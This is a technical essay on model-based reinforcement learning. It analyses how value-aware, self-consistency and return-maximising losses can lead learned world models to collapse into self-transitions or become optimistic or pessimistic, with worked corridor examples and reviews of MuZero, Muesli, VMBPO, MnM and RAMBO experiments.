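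If every step earns the same reward c forever, then V = c/(1 − γ) in every state, and the formula gives exactly zero. For example, a cart that balances a pole might earn 1 for each step the pole stays up. With γ = 0.99 and a policy that never lets the pole fall, the value is always 100. The cart rolls back and forth and the pole wobbles, but a model in which neither moves would still match the value of every state the policy visits. That model could not predict which pushes would make the pole fall.

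The quantity (1 − γ)V(s) is the constant reward per step that would be worth as much as the agent's actual future. The self-transition error is the difference between this constant reward and the reward the agent has just received, divided by γ. The error is therefore large only at steps where the reward is unusual for that part of the task.

Go, chess and shogi are an extreme case because MuZero uses no discount and no reward arrives before the end of the game. With γ = 1 and r = 0, the formula again gives zero, as long as both players follow the policy and the value is always measured from the same player's side. The policy loss then has to keep the predicted position changing. It is well suited to this because a good move is usually illegal or pointless once someone has played it.

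The results in Go suggest that this works. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with its predecessor AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator, and gave both up to ten seconds per move, against about 0.1 seconds in training. MuZero did just as well, which would hardly be possible if its model ignored the moves. In Atari, more search helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per decision. They write that this may be because the model was less accurate. The agent also played well when it took its actions straight from the policy network, so a high score in Atari is weak evidence that the model predicts the effects of actions.

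### A corridor of five cells

The policy loss can't help prevent collapse when the right action is the same everywhere. An example is a corridor like the earlier one, but with five cells numbered 1 to 5 and a discount of 0.99. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can *stay* or *step*, and its policy is to step. The table gives the penalty for predicting, in each cell, that stepping leaves the agent where it is.

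| Cell | Value | Value of the next cell | Size of the error | Squared error | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9703 | 0.9801 | 0.0098 | 0.000096 | 0.0097 |
| 2 | 0.9801 | 0.9900 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 | 0.0098 |
| 3 | 0.9900 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.000100 | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 |

In cell 1, the error is 0.0098 and the action gap between stepping and staying is 0.0097. They are close because, when both actions earn the same reward, the gap is γ(V(s′) − V(s)), which is the error multiplied by γ. The value error that the loss barely penalizes is therefore the entire difference in value between a good action and a useless one. A planner can pick the right action whenever the gap is above zero, but the training loss uses the square of the error, which is about a hundred times smaller than the error.

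In cell 4, the agent collects its reward on leaving and nothing of value follows, so the value should drop from 1 to 0. Predicting a self-transition there misses the whole drop and gives a loss of 1, about ten thousand times the loss in cell 1, although the action gap is nearly the same. A model that gets only this last move wrong has an average loss of 0.25 over the four moves, compared with 0.00007 for a model that gets only this move right. The second model is useless to a planner in cell 1, because it predicts that no sequence of actions leads out of that cell.

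The collapse is therefore a threat where values are flat, and the loss resists it strongly where they jump. But this protection depends on how the program handles the end of an episode. Many programs use a separate flag that sets the next state's value to 0 at the end, whatever the model predicted. The predicted state then has no effect on the loss and the heavy penalty disappears. MuZero uses no such flag in its search tree. Its training treats the end as an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave, so the step into it still has a value target. (Once the agent is there, a self-transition is the right prediction.)

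Values are also the same in every state before the agent first finds the reward. If all estimates start at 0, every model of the corridor has a value loss of exactly 0, including the collapsed one. Voelcker and colleagues mention this stage of training as one reason recent agents add a latent consistency loss, which lets the model learn meaningful transitions before the value estimates are useful.

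A larger set of functions would make the loss for predicting no change large in every cell. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* recounts a 2018 proof about sets that contain every function whose value changes by at most C per unit of distance. For such a set, Farahmand's original worst-case loss equals C² times the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn the predicted distribution of next states into the true one. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, a predicted self-transition is wrong by a distance of 1. The true value function falls by 1 between cells 4 and 5, so the set includes it only if C is at least 1. The loss for a self-transition is then at least 1 in every cell. But this loss also includes errors about movements that don't affect value, which value-aware learning was meant to ignore.

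### When the next state is random

In a deterministic corridor, predicting the true transition always gives a lower loss than predicting a self-transition, if only slightly. When outcomes are random, predicting the self-transition can give a much lower loss.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. At γ = 0.99, the current state is worth 0.495. To compute the loss, the agent draws one next state from its stochastic model and takes the squared difference between that state's value and the value of the recorded next state. A perfect model draws each outcome half the time, so its draw differs from the record half the time. Each mismatch gives a loss of 1, so the average loss is 0.5. A model that always predicts that the state won't change is off by 0.505 or 0.495, and its average loss is 0.250025.

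Voelcker and colleagues prove that, in general, the sampled loss equals the intended loss plus the variance of the predicted values and a term for the environment's own randomness, which no model can change. Minimising the sampled loss therefore selects models whose predicted values vary too little, even with unlimited data and a model class that contains the true model. They call such a loss uncalibrated.

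The theorem isn't about self-transitions, and the link to them comes from the arithmetic above, not from an observation in the paper. The link partly explains why a model would predict the current state rather than another state of equal value, which the value loss in the wait/go example did not explain. An uncalibrated loss favours any single state whose value is near the average of the possible outcomes. The current state always qualifies when there is no reward, because the Bellman equation makes its value γ times that average. Other states may match the average better, but the agent might not have any such states.

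The proposed correction draws at least two next states from the model, estimates the variance from them, and subtracts it. In the example, the true model's loss becomes 0.25 and the self-transition's stays at 0.250025, so the true model has the lower loss again, but only by 0.000025. The correction removes the bias towards false certainty, but the loss remains just as flat.

MuZero's version of the loss has a further problem with stochastic models because it also trains the value function. It adjusts the value of the state the model sampled to match the return that followed the recorded state, which may be a different state. In the example, whichever outcome the model sampled, its target would be 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so this loss would move both values towards 0.5. *λ-models* (2023) had already proved that the learned value function can be wrong even when the model is perfect.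 Making the values of different outcomes more similar would also reduce the model's loss for confusing them, though this is again an inference. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model, and training the value function in the ordinary way on individual states.

These biases don't arise in a deterministic model such as MuZero's, because its predictions have no variance. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic model gives the correct expected value even in a random environment. In the example, it would predict a state worth 0.5, although no state with that value ever follows. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model, and a self-transition would again give a value only 0.005 away from the target.

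In tests on 1,000 small random environments, with a fixed policy and the true rewards, the correction reliably gave the lowest value error except where the environment was nearly deterministic. It clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on a simulated humanoid robot and made less difference on a simulated dog robot.

### Evidence from trained agents

In experiments by He and colleagues, MuZero's model predicted values accurately for only a few steps, even under the agent's own policy. The predicted sum of rewards became steadily less accurate as the horizon grew to the five or ten steps used in training. The model was worse still for unfamiliar policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later.

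To test how well the model supports planning on its own, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance from the search, so that the search treated all actions alike. They estimated the value at the end of each branch from random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search with the real dynamics. With the guidance restored, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

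We would expect this from a model that underestimates the effects of unusual actions. In Cart Pole, a model that predicted no movement would get every reward right until the real pole fell, so it would be wrong on exactly the sequences that a good policy avoids. But a lack of data would explain the same failure, and He and colleagues measured errors in predicted reward, not predicted movement. They cite de Vries and colleagues, who found that MuZero's latent dynamics can diverge considerably from the real transitions. He and colleagues also caution that their conclusions may not hold for agents with additional losses on the latent state.

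Matching states closely doesn't guarantee a useful model either. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a model, written as code, that matched the environment to within a billionth everywhere it was tested. A planner using it obtained almost none of the available return because the code lacked a rule that the test data never triggered. Reweighting the loss can't fix that kind of error.

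The clearest direct comparison of value matching and state matching is in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control* by Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021). They trained agents on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, from images with driving videos playing in the background. Their baseline agent learned to predict the next latent state and the reward. The value-aware variant replaced the latent-state target with a value target, so the predicted state only had to have the same value as the real one. The variant scored worse than the baseline, both with and without the reward prediction, even though the setting should have suited value-aware learning because the background was irrelevant to the task.

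Tomar and colleagues suggest that the moving background makes the value estimates too noisy to serve as targets. In the corridor, a small amount of noise is enough to do this. If the value target in cell 1 had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would take about 100 recorded steps for the difference of 0.0098 to reach two standard errors.

Nearly constant values could also explain the result, even without noise. The tasks pay a reward at nearly every step, and the discount is 0.99, so a figure walking at a constant speed earns about the same reward each time and its value barely changes. The model would then learn very little about how the legs move from a value-matching loss. Tomar and colleagues compared scores, which can't distinguish between the two explanations or show whether the predicted states had stopped changing.

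Voelcker and colleagues found that Farahmand's 2018 loss trains stably in a modern latent-space agent, despite earlier reports that it was unstable. But on the humanoid tasks, the agent achieved only trivial performance until they added a loss that ties the predicted latent state to the encoding of the real next observation.

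## What happened when models and values were trained to agree with each other?

In 2021, Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to this failure. They used value estimates to update the transition model on imagined rollouts. They call a model and a value function self-consistent if the values satisfy the Bellman equation for the agent's policy under the model's rewards and transitions. The true model and values are self-consistent, but so are many false pairs, so every agent in the study also kept learning from real transitions.

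The researchers hoped that the extra training would speed up learning by letting information pass between rewards, transitions and values. It did in some versions, but in others it made the agent worse. They suspected a different kind of collapse from the one in the corridor.

### Three losses with the same value

The agent starts in a state s₀ and follows a policy inside the model. At each imagined state sₖ, the loss compares the value V(sₖ) with the target R(sₖ, aₖ) + γV(sₖ₊₁). Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions, where stop[…] marks a stop-gradient and each loss adds up over the steps of the rollout:

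Residual: (R(sₖ, aₖ) + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ))²

Direct: (stop[R(sₖ, aₖ) + γV(sₖ₊₁)] − V(sₖ))²

Reverse: (R(sₖ, aₖ) + γV(sₖ₊₁) − stop[V(sₖ)])²

All three losses have the same value for any given rollout and differ only in what the gradient can change. Dyna also uses the direct loss, but updates only the value function.

| Loss | Reward model | Transition model | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | No | No | At sₖ |
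| Residual | Yes | Yes, from the first comparison | At sₖ and sₖ₊₁ |
| Direct | No | Yes, from the second comparison | At sₖ |
| Reverse | Yes | Yes, from the first comparison | At sₖ₊₁ |

The direct loss changes the transition model indirectly, through the states it predicts. V(s₀) doesn't depend on the model, so the first comparison changes only the value function. But the model predicted s₁, so the second comparison can reduce the error in V(s₁) either by changing the value of that state or by changing the model to predict a different state.

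In the same four-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9, the agent has a correct model and a policy that always steps. Its values are all correct except B's, which it estimates as 0.5 instead of 0.9. The imagined rollout goes from A to B to C, and the target at B is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The direct loss correctly raises V(B) towards 0.9. But it also moves the predicted outcome of stepping from A, which was already correct, past B towards cells of higher value. In the first comparison, it also lowers V(A), which was already correct, towards 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

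In the second comparison, the reverse loss holds V(B) fixed at 0.5 and lowers the target toward it. It can do this by lowering the predicted reward, lowering V(C), or shifting the predicted next state after B away from C. Predicting that B leads back to itself would cut the loss for that comparison from 0.16 to 0.0025. The first comparison counteracts this because it holds V(A) fixed at 0.81, which raises V(B). The residual loss combines all of these changes.

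### False worlds that are self-consistent

Farquhar and colleagues worried that the residual loss would make it easier for the agent to learn a degenerate solution, such as predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere. That solution satisfies the equation at every step, since 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0.

An example with one state shows how training could get there. Suppose the only action returns the agent to the same state with a reward of 1, so the correct value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent has learned the reward but still estimates the value as 0. Training both estimates on the residual loss alone, with equal learning rates, moves the reward to about 0.01 and the value to about 0.1. The gradient for the reward is ten times as large as the gradient for the value, so nearly all of the reduction in the residual comes from making the reward estimate wrong.

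This solution does not constrain transitions, because with zero rewards and zero values the loss is 0 whether the model is accurate, frozen or random. The flat value function also provides no gradient to change the predictions. The paper's degenerate solution is therefore a collapse of rewards and values that need not involve self-transitions.

A model in which nothing changes can also be self-consistent. If every action leaves the state unchanged, the Bellman equation becomes V(s) = R/(1 − γ). In the four-cell corridor, the collapsed model can keep all the correct values if it predicts rewards of 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1 for stepping from A, B and C, where the true rewards are 0, 0 and 1. If it keeps the true rewards instead, A and B must be worth 0 and C must be worth 10, because the agent would collect the same reward at every step forever.

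Real data would contradict either version, though not equally strongly. In A, a predicted reward of 0.081 gives a squared error of only 0.0066, while in C the squared error is 0.81. As before, the false model has a small error where nothing is happening and a large one where a reward arrives. The direct loss can't take the first route by itself, because it never changes the reward model.

### Random problems with 20 states

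Farquhar and colleagues first tested the losses on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated environments. These had 20 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.99. Each state had between 1 and 20 possible successors, and the rewards came from a normal distribution. In each round, the agent collected eight real transitions and used them to update its values, rewards and transition table. It then ran one of the imagined updates from every state. They ran each experiment with both a maximum-likelihood model and a value-equivalent one, using 30 random seeds for each.

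In the policy evaluation test, the agent estimated the values of a fixed random policy. Dyna learned faster than an agent without a model, and learning was faster still with the direct loss, for both kinds of model. The residual loss was ineffective, and the reverse loss was harmful.

The one-state example gives the same order if real data keep the reward at 1. Each direct update then removes a share of the value error proportional to 1 − γ, while each residual update removes a share proportional to (1 − γ)², which is a hundred times smaller at a discount of 0.99. The reverse loss moves the value the wrong way because it holds the current estimate of 0 fixed and lowers the target, which contains the value of the same state. This derivation is not from the paper, but the paper cites earlier work in which residual methods converged slowly or missed the true values.

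The learning rates may also have favoured the direct loss. The paper lists a single learning rate for the self-consistency updates for each kind of model, chosen for the lowest final value error across all the variants. A rate that worked well for the best loss might not have worked well for the other two.

The differences between the methods were smaller in the control test, where the agent used its model to choose actions and took a random one 10% of the time. The direct loss still gave the best final performance, but the residual and reverse losses were competitive. One possible reason is that control only requires ranking the actions correctly, which the agent can still do if their values are all wrong by similar amounts. Another is that the policy could now change, which gave the agent a correct way to remove some of the residuals.

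The test that comes closest to showing corruption is one in which Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the initial reward model and measured how much worse the value estimates became during training. As the noise grew, the estimates worsened more under the direct update than under Dyna, especially with a maximum-likelihood model. Both agents learned their rewards from the same kind of real data, so the difference must come from how the imagined updates used the bad rewards. Under Dyna, bad rewards can spoil only the values. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the damage to the dynamics described earlier. That explanation fits the gradients, but they plotted the error in the values, not in the transitions.

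Noise in the initial values had a less certain effect. The advantage of the direct loss over Dyna seemed to grow slightly as the values got worse, but the confidence intervals overlapped. According to the paper, some bad initial values could produce errors that reinforce themselves.

### Sokoban, Atari and Go

For the larger tests, Farquhar and colleagues used a variant of Muesli, an agent that learns a MuZero-style latent model but improves its policy by looking one step ahead instead of searching a tree. Its model learns from real rewards, value targets and policy targets, with no loss on the latent state. The team added each self-consistency loss to this training and ran five seeds on each of five Atari games and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

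The residual loss hurt performance more than it had in the Garnet problems. The direct loss helped the agent learn from less experience in every environment except one. The reverse loss helped in several, but less consistently.

Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that the residual loss probably failed because the model converged on "degenerate trivially self-consistent solutions" that made the losses on real data worse. They don't report how often the model predicted self-transitions, whether its predictions still depended on the action, or whether its rewards and values had shrunk towards zero.

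The researchers consider the conjecture consistent with the success of the two versions that use a stop-gradient. The direct loss fits this reading because it can't change the rewards. The reverse loss supports it less, because it can change the rewards, the transitions and the next state's value, and zero rewards and values everywhere would satisfy it too. The residual loss also has other known weaknesses. It converges slowly, and it squares each sampled residual before averaging, which favours a model that ignores the action when the policy is stochastic. Either weakness could have hurt the agent without any collapse.

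The most surprising result came when Farquhar and colleagues tried Dyna. Training only the value predictor on rollouts from the value-equivalent model consistently made the agent worse. They believed they were the first to combine Dyna with a value-equivalent model. An earlier agent had learned to play Atari games well from imagined rollouts, but its model was trained by maximum likelihood. A plausible reason for the difference is that Muesli's model learns only from action sequences the agent actually took. Imagined rollouts contain other sequences, and He and colleagues later found that MuZero's model is unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour.

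If so, it matters that the successful losses also changed the model. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues applied self-consistency to the model alone and left the value function to learn from real data. This worked about as well as changing both. The agent improved even though imagined value errors changed the dynamics and not the value function. Value errors that reach the model therefore don't always corrupt it, at least when the model also learns from real rewards and returns.

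Part of the benefit may have come from a better encoder, the network that processes the screen, rather than from better predictions. In another test, the agent never used its model to choose actions or compute values. The model served only as an extra training task for the encoder, yet self-consistency still raised the scores. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the transitions became more accurate.

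On all 57 Atari games, with four seeds, the best version of the direct loss modestly improved Muesli's median score. It also helped a Muesli agent that learned 9×9 Go through self-play do better against Pachi, an open-source Go program, both with and without tree search at test time.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude from the Go result that the model was robust enough for planning. A helpful search makes a severe collapse unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller errors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that MuZero's latent states gradually become inaccurate over a rollout, and that its planning can correct for this and maintain its level of play.

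### The choice of imagined actions

By default, the imagined actions came from the agent's current policy. Farquhar and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, using the direct loss. One took a random action half the time. Another avoided the agent's real first action and then followed the policy. The last replayed the agent's real sequence of actions but computed the rewards and value targets from the model.

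Replaying the real actions did considerably worse than sampling new ones. The other choices made little difference in most games, although the half-random policy helped in two. The best variant combined the half-random policy with small random changes to the starting latent state, and the experiments on the 57 games used this variant. Performance fell once the imagined rollouts went beyond about five steps, the length over which the model learned from real data.

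These tests don't recreate the wait/go example, even though they apply the policy's values to actions that the policy would rarely choose. There are two reasons. The first is that V-Trace gives an imagined *go* a weight of 0 if the policy always waits, so the imagined *go* produces no error.

The second reason would hold even without V-Trace. In the wait/go example, the loss compares the value of s with the value of the state that *go* leads to. The direct loss changes the prediction for *go* only through the next comparison, which starts from the predicted state. If the model predicts G, that comparison is between V(G) and what the policy would earn from G onwards. With correct values these agree, so nothing pushes the prediction back to s. The version for latent models also leaves out the comparison at s₀, so it never compares the outcome of the first imagined action with the value of the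 state before it.

The reverse loss can produce the wait/go pressure if it includes that first comparison. But if an agent that always waits samples actions from its own policy, it never imagines going, and if it samples from another policy, V-Trace removes the error. Recreating the example would require the reverse loss, another source of actions and no correction, and the paper reports no run with that combination.

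### When the values are frozen and correct

The policy evaluation test on Garnet problems is the closest match to a frozen value target, because the policy never changed and the reverse loss held V(sₖ) fixed. The reverse loss did harm in this test, but a more recent method shows that holding the value fixed can't alone explain the harm.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) try to extract the world model that a trained agent's values imply. Their method, P-learning, freezes the agent's action values, policies and rewards, and adjusts only a transition model until the Bellman equation holds. The loss compares the target with Q(s, a) instead of V(s), so if the action values are correct, training does not change an accurate model.

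If the values come from only a few reward functions, many models may fit them. For a model in the form of a table, Letcher and colleagues prove that training converges to

P∞ = W⁺Q + (I − W⁺W)P₀

W has a row for each reward function and a column for each possible next state. Each entry is the reward for arriving in that state plus the discounted value of being there. W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, used in place of an inverse when W has none, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the part of the model that the action values determine. The second is what remains of the initial model P₀. For example, if another state H has the same reward and value as G, training never corrects a model that initially predicts that *go* leads to H. With enough independent reward functions, the second term is zero, and exact action values then give the true transitions.

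In practice, the values don't have to be exact everywhere. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The action values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model did nearly as well as possible on three new goals, including one that required a particular speed of rotation.

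A single reward function leaves much less room for error. In a deterministic environment, no method can guarantee the right next state once the errors in the action values reach half the smallest difference between two columns of W. In the four-cell corridor, with a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, that limit is about 0.005, because neighbouring cells have such similar values.

P-learning also avoids the feedback in joint training. Letcher and colleagues extract the model after the agent has finished learning, so a bad model can't affect the values that trained it. In a self-consistent agent, the values help train the model, which in turn supplies targets for the values.

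### Later work

Two follow-up papers use related comparisons but rely on real data to rule out false solutions. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Filos, Vértes and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Farquhar's, measure the disagreement between model and values without training the agent to remove it. They unroll the model for zero, one, two or more steps, estimate the starting state's value each time, and treat the spread of the estimates as a sign of what the agent hasn't learned.

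Filos and colleagues measured the spread in procedurally generated video games, where each level has a new layout. The spread was low on levels that the agent had trained on and higher on unseen ones, and it fell on the unseen levels as the agent trained on more layouts. They argue that the model and the values avoid degenerate self-consistent solutions because both learn only from real experience. If an agent trained directly to shrink the spread on imagined data, a low spread would be weaker evidence of accuracy, since even the frozen corridor with false rewards has no spread.

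Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, have the model imagine the results of actions the agent took, and train it so that each imagined state has the same action values as the real state at that point. For the action taken, the target is a return that includes real rewards, and they note that a constant output can't match these because they vary. For the other actions, they stop the gradient through the targets to avoid a trivial solution. They also keep a loss on the latent state, because early value estimates are too inaccurate to train the model on their own. On a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play per Atari game, the method had the best results at the time among agents that don't search.

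Joint training can fail even with real data. *λ-models* found that in stochastic environments, neither the model nor the value function converges to the correct solution when trained with the MuZero loss.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. The computing time may be one reason, since the reported runs took about 50,000 hours on Google's TPU v3 chips and the preliminary work took about as much again. But the Garnet problems are tiny, and they would be enough to test directly for the collapse. By symmetry, each state in the true transition table leads back to itself with an average probability of 5%. A researcher could rerun the residual and reverse losses and check whether that probability rises in the learned table.

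## What does a model learn when it is trained to raise the return?

A self-consistency loss falls when the model and the values agree, whether on a high return or a low one. Other methods train the model in one direction, usually to raise the return but sometimes to lower it.

In the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, C has the highest value, 1. If nothing else constrains the model, it maximises the value of the next state by predicting C from every cell, whichever action the agent takes. It therefore ignores the action everywhere, but predicts a self-transition only in C. Relearning the values inside this model makes the problem worse because, if the predicted rewards stay the same, V(C) rises from 1 to 10, as it does in the fully collapsed corridor.

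### A penalty for departing from the true dynamics

A usable method has to penalise the model for such predictions. For a given state and action, let p(s′) be the true probability of each next state, q(s′) the model's probability, and λ the strength of the penalty. The model maximises

Σ q(s′)V(s′) − λ Σ q(s′) log[q(s′)/p(s′)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. To find the best q with V held fixed, set the derivative for each next state to zero, using a multiplier μ to make the probabilities add up to 1:

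V(s′) − λ log[q(s′)/p(s′)] − λ − μ = 0

Solving for q gives

q(s′|s, a) ∝ p(s′|s, a) · exp(V(s′)/λ)

*Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (Chow, Ryu and colleagues, 2020) derives this formula with λ = 1 and calls it an "exponential twisting" of the dynamics. It controls the strength of the twisting by scaling the rewards instead of changing λ.

Suppose an action moves the agent with probability 0.9 to a state worth 1 less than the current one, and leaves it in place with probability 0.1. At λ = 0.5, staying has weight 0.1 × e² = 0.74 and moving has weight 0.9, so the model predicts staying with probability 0.74/1.64 = 0.45. The table repeats this calculation, which ignores rewards and discounting, for other values of λ.

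| λ | Predicted chance of staying | Predicted change in value | Change in value minus the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 0.23 | −0.77 | −0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.45 |

Waiting would change the value by 0, so the true action gap between waiting and this action is 0.9. At λ = 0.2 the gap in the model is only 0.06, so the harmful action looks almost the same as waiting. If the policy is also penalized for the model's optimism, half of the gap remains, as the last column shows.

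Whether the model exaggerates staying or moving depends on the values. If the other state were worth 1 more, then at λ = 0.5 the predicted chance of staying would fall to 0.015, and the model would exaggerate movement. Value maximisation creates errors where neighbouring states differ a lot in value, but the reweighting hardly matters where their values are nearly equal. At λ = 0.2, for example, a difference of 0.01 changes the odds by only 5%. Value matching has the opposite weakness, because it permits errors between states with nearly equal values.

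The formula also gives a next state zero probability under q if it has zero probability under p, however high that state's value. With an exact penalty, q therefore matches p in a deterministic environment, and an action that always moves the agent can't become a self-transition. But agents have to estimate p, and a neural network rarely gives any outcome a probability of exactly zero. If the estimate wrongly gives staying a probability of 0.001 in the example, the reweighted model raises it to 0.13 at λ = 0.2 and 0.96 at λ = 0.1.

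Chow and colleagues avoid some of this danger by fitting their model only to recorded transitions. They give each transition a weight that grows exponentially with the value of the state it reached. In 100 recorded tries of the example action, about 10 would leave the agent in place, and at λ = 0.2 each of those would count 148 times as much as a move. The fit exaggerates lucky outcomes in the data, but it doesn't reward the model for predicting outcomes that never occurred.

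### Why the model becomes optimistic

The exponential comes from treating control as a problem of inference, an approach that Levine (2018) reviews in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Each time step gets a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent acted optimally, and the probability of "yes" is proportional to the exponential of the reward. The algorithm assumes that the answer was yes at every step and infers what the agent probably did. But success can come from good luck as well as good actions, so this inference can make a poor action look good, just as someone who studied only lottery winners would conclude that buying a ticket is a good idea.

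With exact inference, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

An action with a 1% chance of reaching a state worth 10 and a 99% chance of reaching one worth 0 has an expected value of 0.1, but the formula gives 5.4, so the agent would prefer it to a guaranteed 1. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking and often undesirable. When the dynamics are deterministic, the logarithm and exponential cancel, so the problem disappears. For random dynamics, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the usual correction is to fix the transitions at their true probabilities and infer only the actions.

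Chow and colleagues deliberately leave the transitions free. Their algorithm, VMBPO, repeatedly fits an optimistic model and a policy together, then uses the result to improve a baseline policy. This gives the model and the policy the same objective, and lets the policy improve on imagined data alone. VMBPO had the highest average return on four of six simulated control tasks. Most of its leads over MBPO, a standard method that trains a policy on short rollouts from a likelihood-trained model, were small. On a one-legged hopping robot, VMBPO scored 2,695 and MBPO scored 2,203, with standard deviations above 900 for both. On a two-legged walker, the scores were 3,592 and 3,575.

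The objective can lead to a worse policy in random environments. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) shows that VMBPO maximises an upper bound on the expected return, roughly equal to the return plus a multiple of its variance. In a test with three states, the state on the right gave slightly more reward than the one on the left, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO learned to go right, although going left was better.

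### An optimistic model that understates the return

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted a shared objective that would bound the return from below. If the policy did well by that measure, it would then be certain to do at least as well in the real environment. Their method, MnM, requires positive rewards and replaces the reward in each imagined step with

(1 − γ) log r(s, a) + log[p(s′|s, a)/q(s′|s, a)] + a constant

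The model and the policy both maximise the discounted sum of these terms along imagined rollouts. The paper proves that this sum never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, for any model and any policy. VMBPO lacks the logarithm around the reward. The ratio of probabilities penalises transitions that the model predicts more often than they happen. In the example at λ = 0.2, the model predicts staying with probability 0.94 instead of 0.1, so every imagined stay incurs a penalty of 2.24.

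Since p is unknown, the agent trains a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones. Given equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier would assign a transition probability C = p/(p + q) of being real. Then C/(1 − C) equals p/q, the ratio used in the reward. For the imagined stay, C is about 0.1. This setup resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce fakes and another to detect them. Here, the model is also trained to produce transitions to high-value states.

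The proof holds only if the classifier is ideal. If a poor classifier gave the imagined stay a 50% chance of being real, the logarithm of the ratio would be 0, so there would be no penalty for the lucky outcome, and the sum could exceed the true return.

Even with an ideal classifier, the best model under this objective is optimistic. Eysenbach and colleagues give it as

q*(τ) ∝ p(τ)R(τ)

where τ is a whole trajectory and R(τ) its discounted return. Their proof covers a more complicated bound that also learns how to discount, for which they have no practical algorithm. The reweighting is gentler than the exponential one. If staying led to a return of 2 and moving to a return of 1, the example action would have a predicted chance of staying of 0.18.

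The first test of the method used a grid of 10 by 10 cells with a reward of 10 at the goal and 0.001 elsewhere. Half the time, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one. In the optimistic model, these random moves tended to point towards the goal. An agent that learned from this false model solved the task faster than one that learned from the correct dynamics. The researchers computed the optimistic model from the true dynamics and the agent's current values, so its only error was optimism. When they reused the model for three new goals, it made little difference for two and was necessary for solving the third.

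One test of the classifier used a deliberately crude model that had to make the same prediction for every cell in a 3 by 3 block, so it couldn't represent obstacles accurately. With the classifier's penalty, the agent avoided the cells where the model was unreliable and reached the goal. Without the penalty, the agent tried to walk through a wall.

### What happened with simulated robots

On harder tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues found that including the classifier's penalty in the policy's reward hurt performance. The penalty discouraged exploration by deterring the agent from trying anything the model had not yet learned to predict. They therefore trained the policy on ordinary rewards and used the new objective only for the model. This version, MnM-approx, has no guarantee even if the classifier is ideal.

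It did about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better than VMBPO on all three. It outperformed MBPO on all four tasks with a robotic claw, and a standard learner without a model on two of them. The paper suggests that its model represented contact between objects more accurately, so optimism may have had little to do with these gains.

In a task where a robot arm has to push a puck, the learned model predicted that the puck would move towards the arm before the arm had touched it. In a task with a running robot, it overestimated how likely the robot was to stay upright after tripping. Both environments are deterministic, so under the exact theory the model should have learned the true dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that a network of limited capacity can't represent those dynamics exactly. Some of what it can't predict looks random, and the value term biases its predictions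 of those outcomes in the agent's favour.

These examples of false dynamics come from visualisations of agents trained with a value term on two tasks, with no count of how often the errors occurred. A model trained only to fool the classifier might make similar mistakes, so comparing its predictions for the same scenes would show how much the value term added. Still, the direction of the errors fits the formula. The puck moved when it should have stayed still, and the trip had less effect than it should have. Value maximisation can therefore lead a model to predict false changes as well as understate real ones.

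### Models trained to lower the return

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, reverse the sign. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't go back to the environment to check a promising idea. The method treats training as a game in which the policy tries to raise its return in the model, and the model tries to lower it while still fitting the data. The model's loss is

w × (value of the policy in the model) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions)

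with w at most 0.0003. With such a small weight, the likelihood dominates wherever there are data. Elsewhere only the value term acts, and the model becomes pessimistic.

To lower the value, the method compares each possible outcome of an action with that action's average:

r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

It then makes the better outcomes less likely and the worse ones more likely. The wait/go loss compared the outcome with V(s), but this loss compares only outcomes of the same action. If the model were certain of a single outcome and Q were exact, the difference would be 0 and the loss would not change the model. But the models in RAMBO predict a spread of outcomes, so there is always a difference for the loss to act on.

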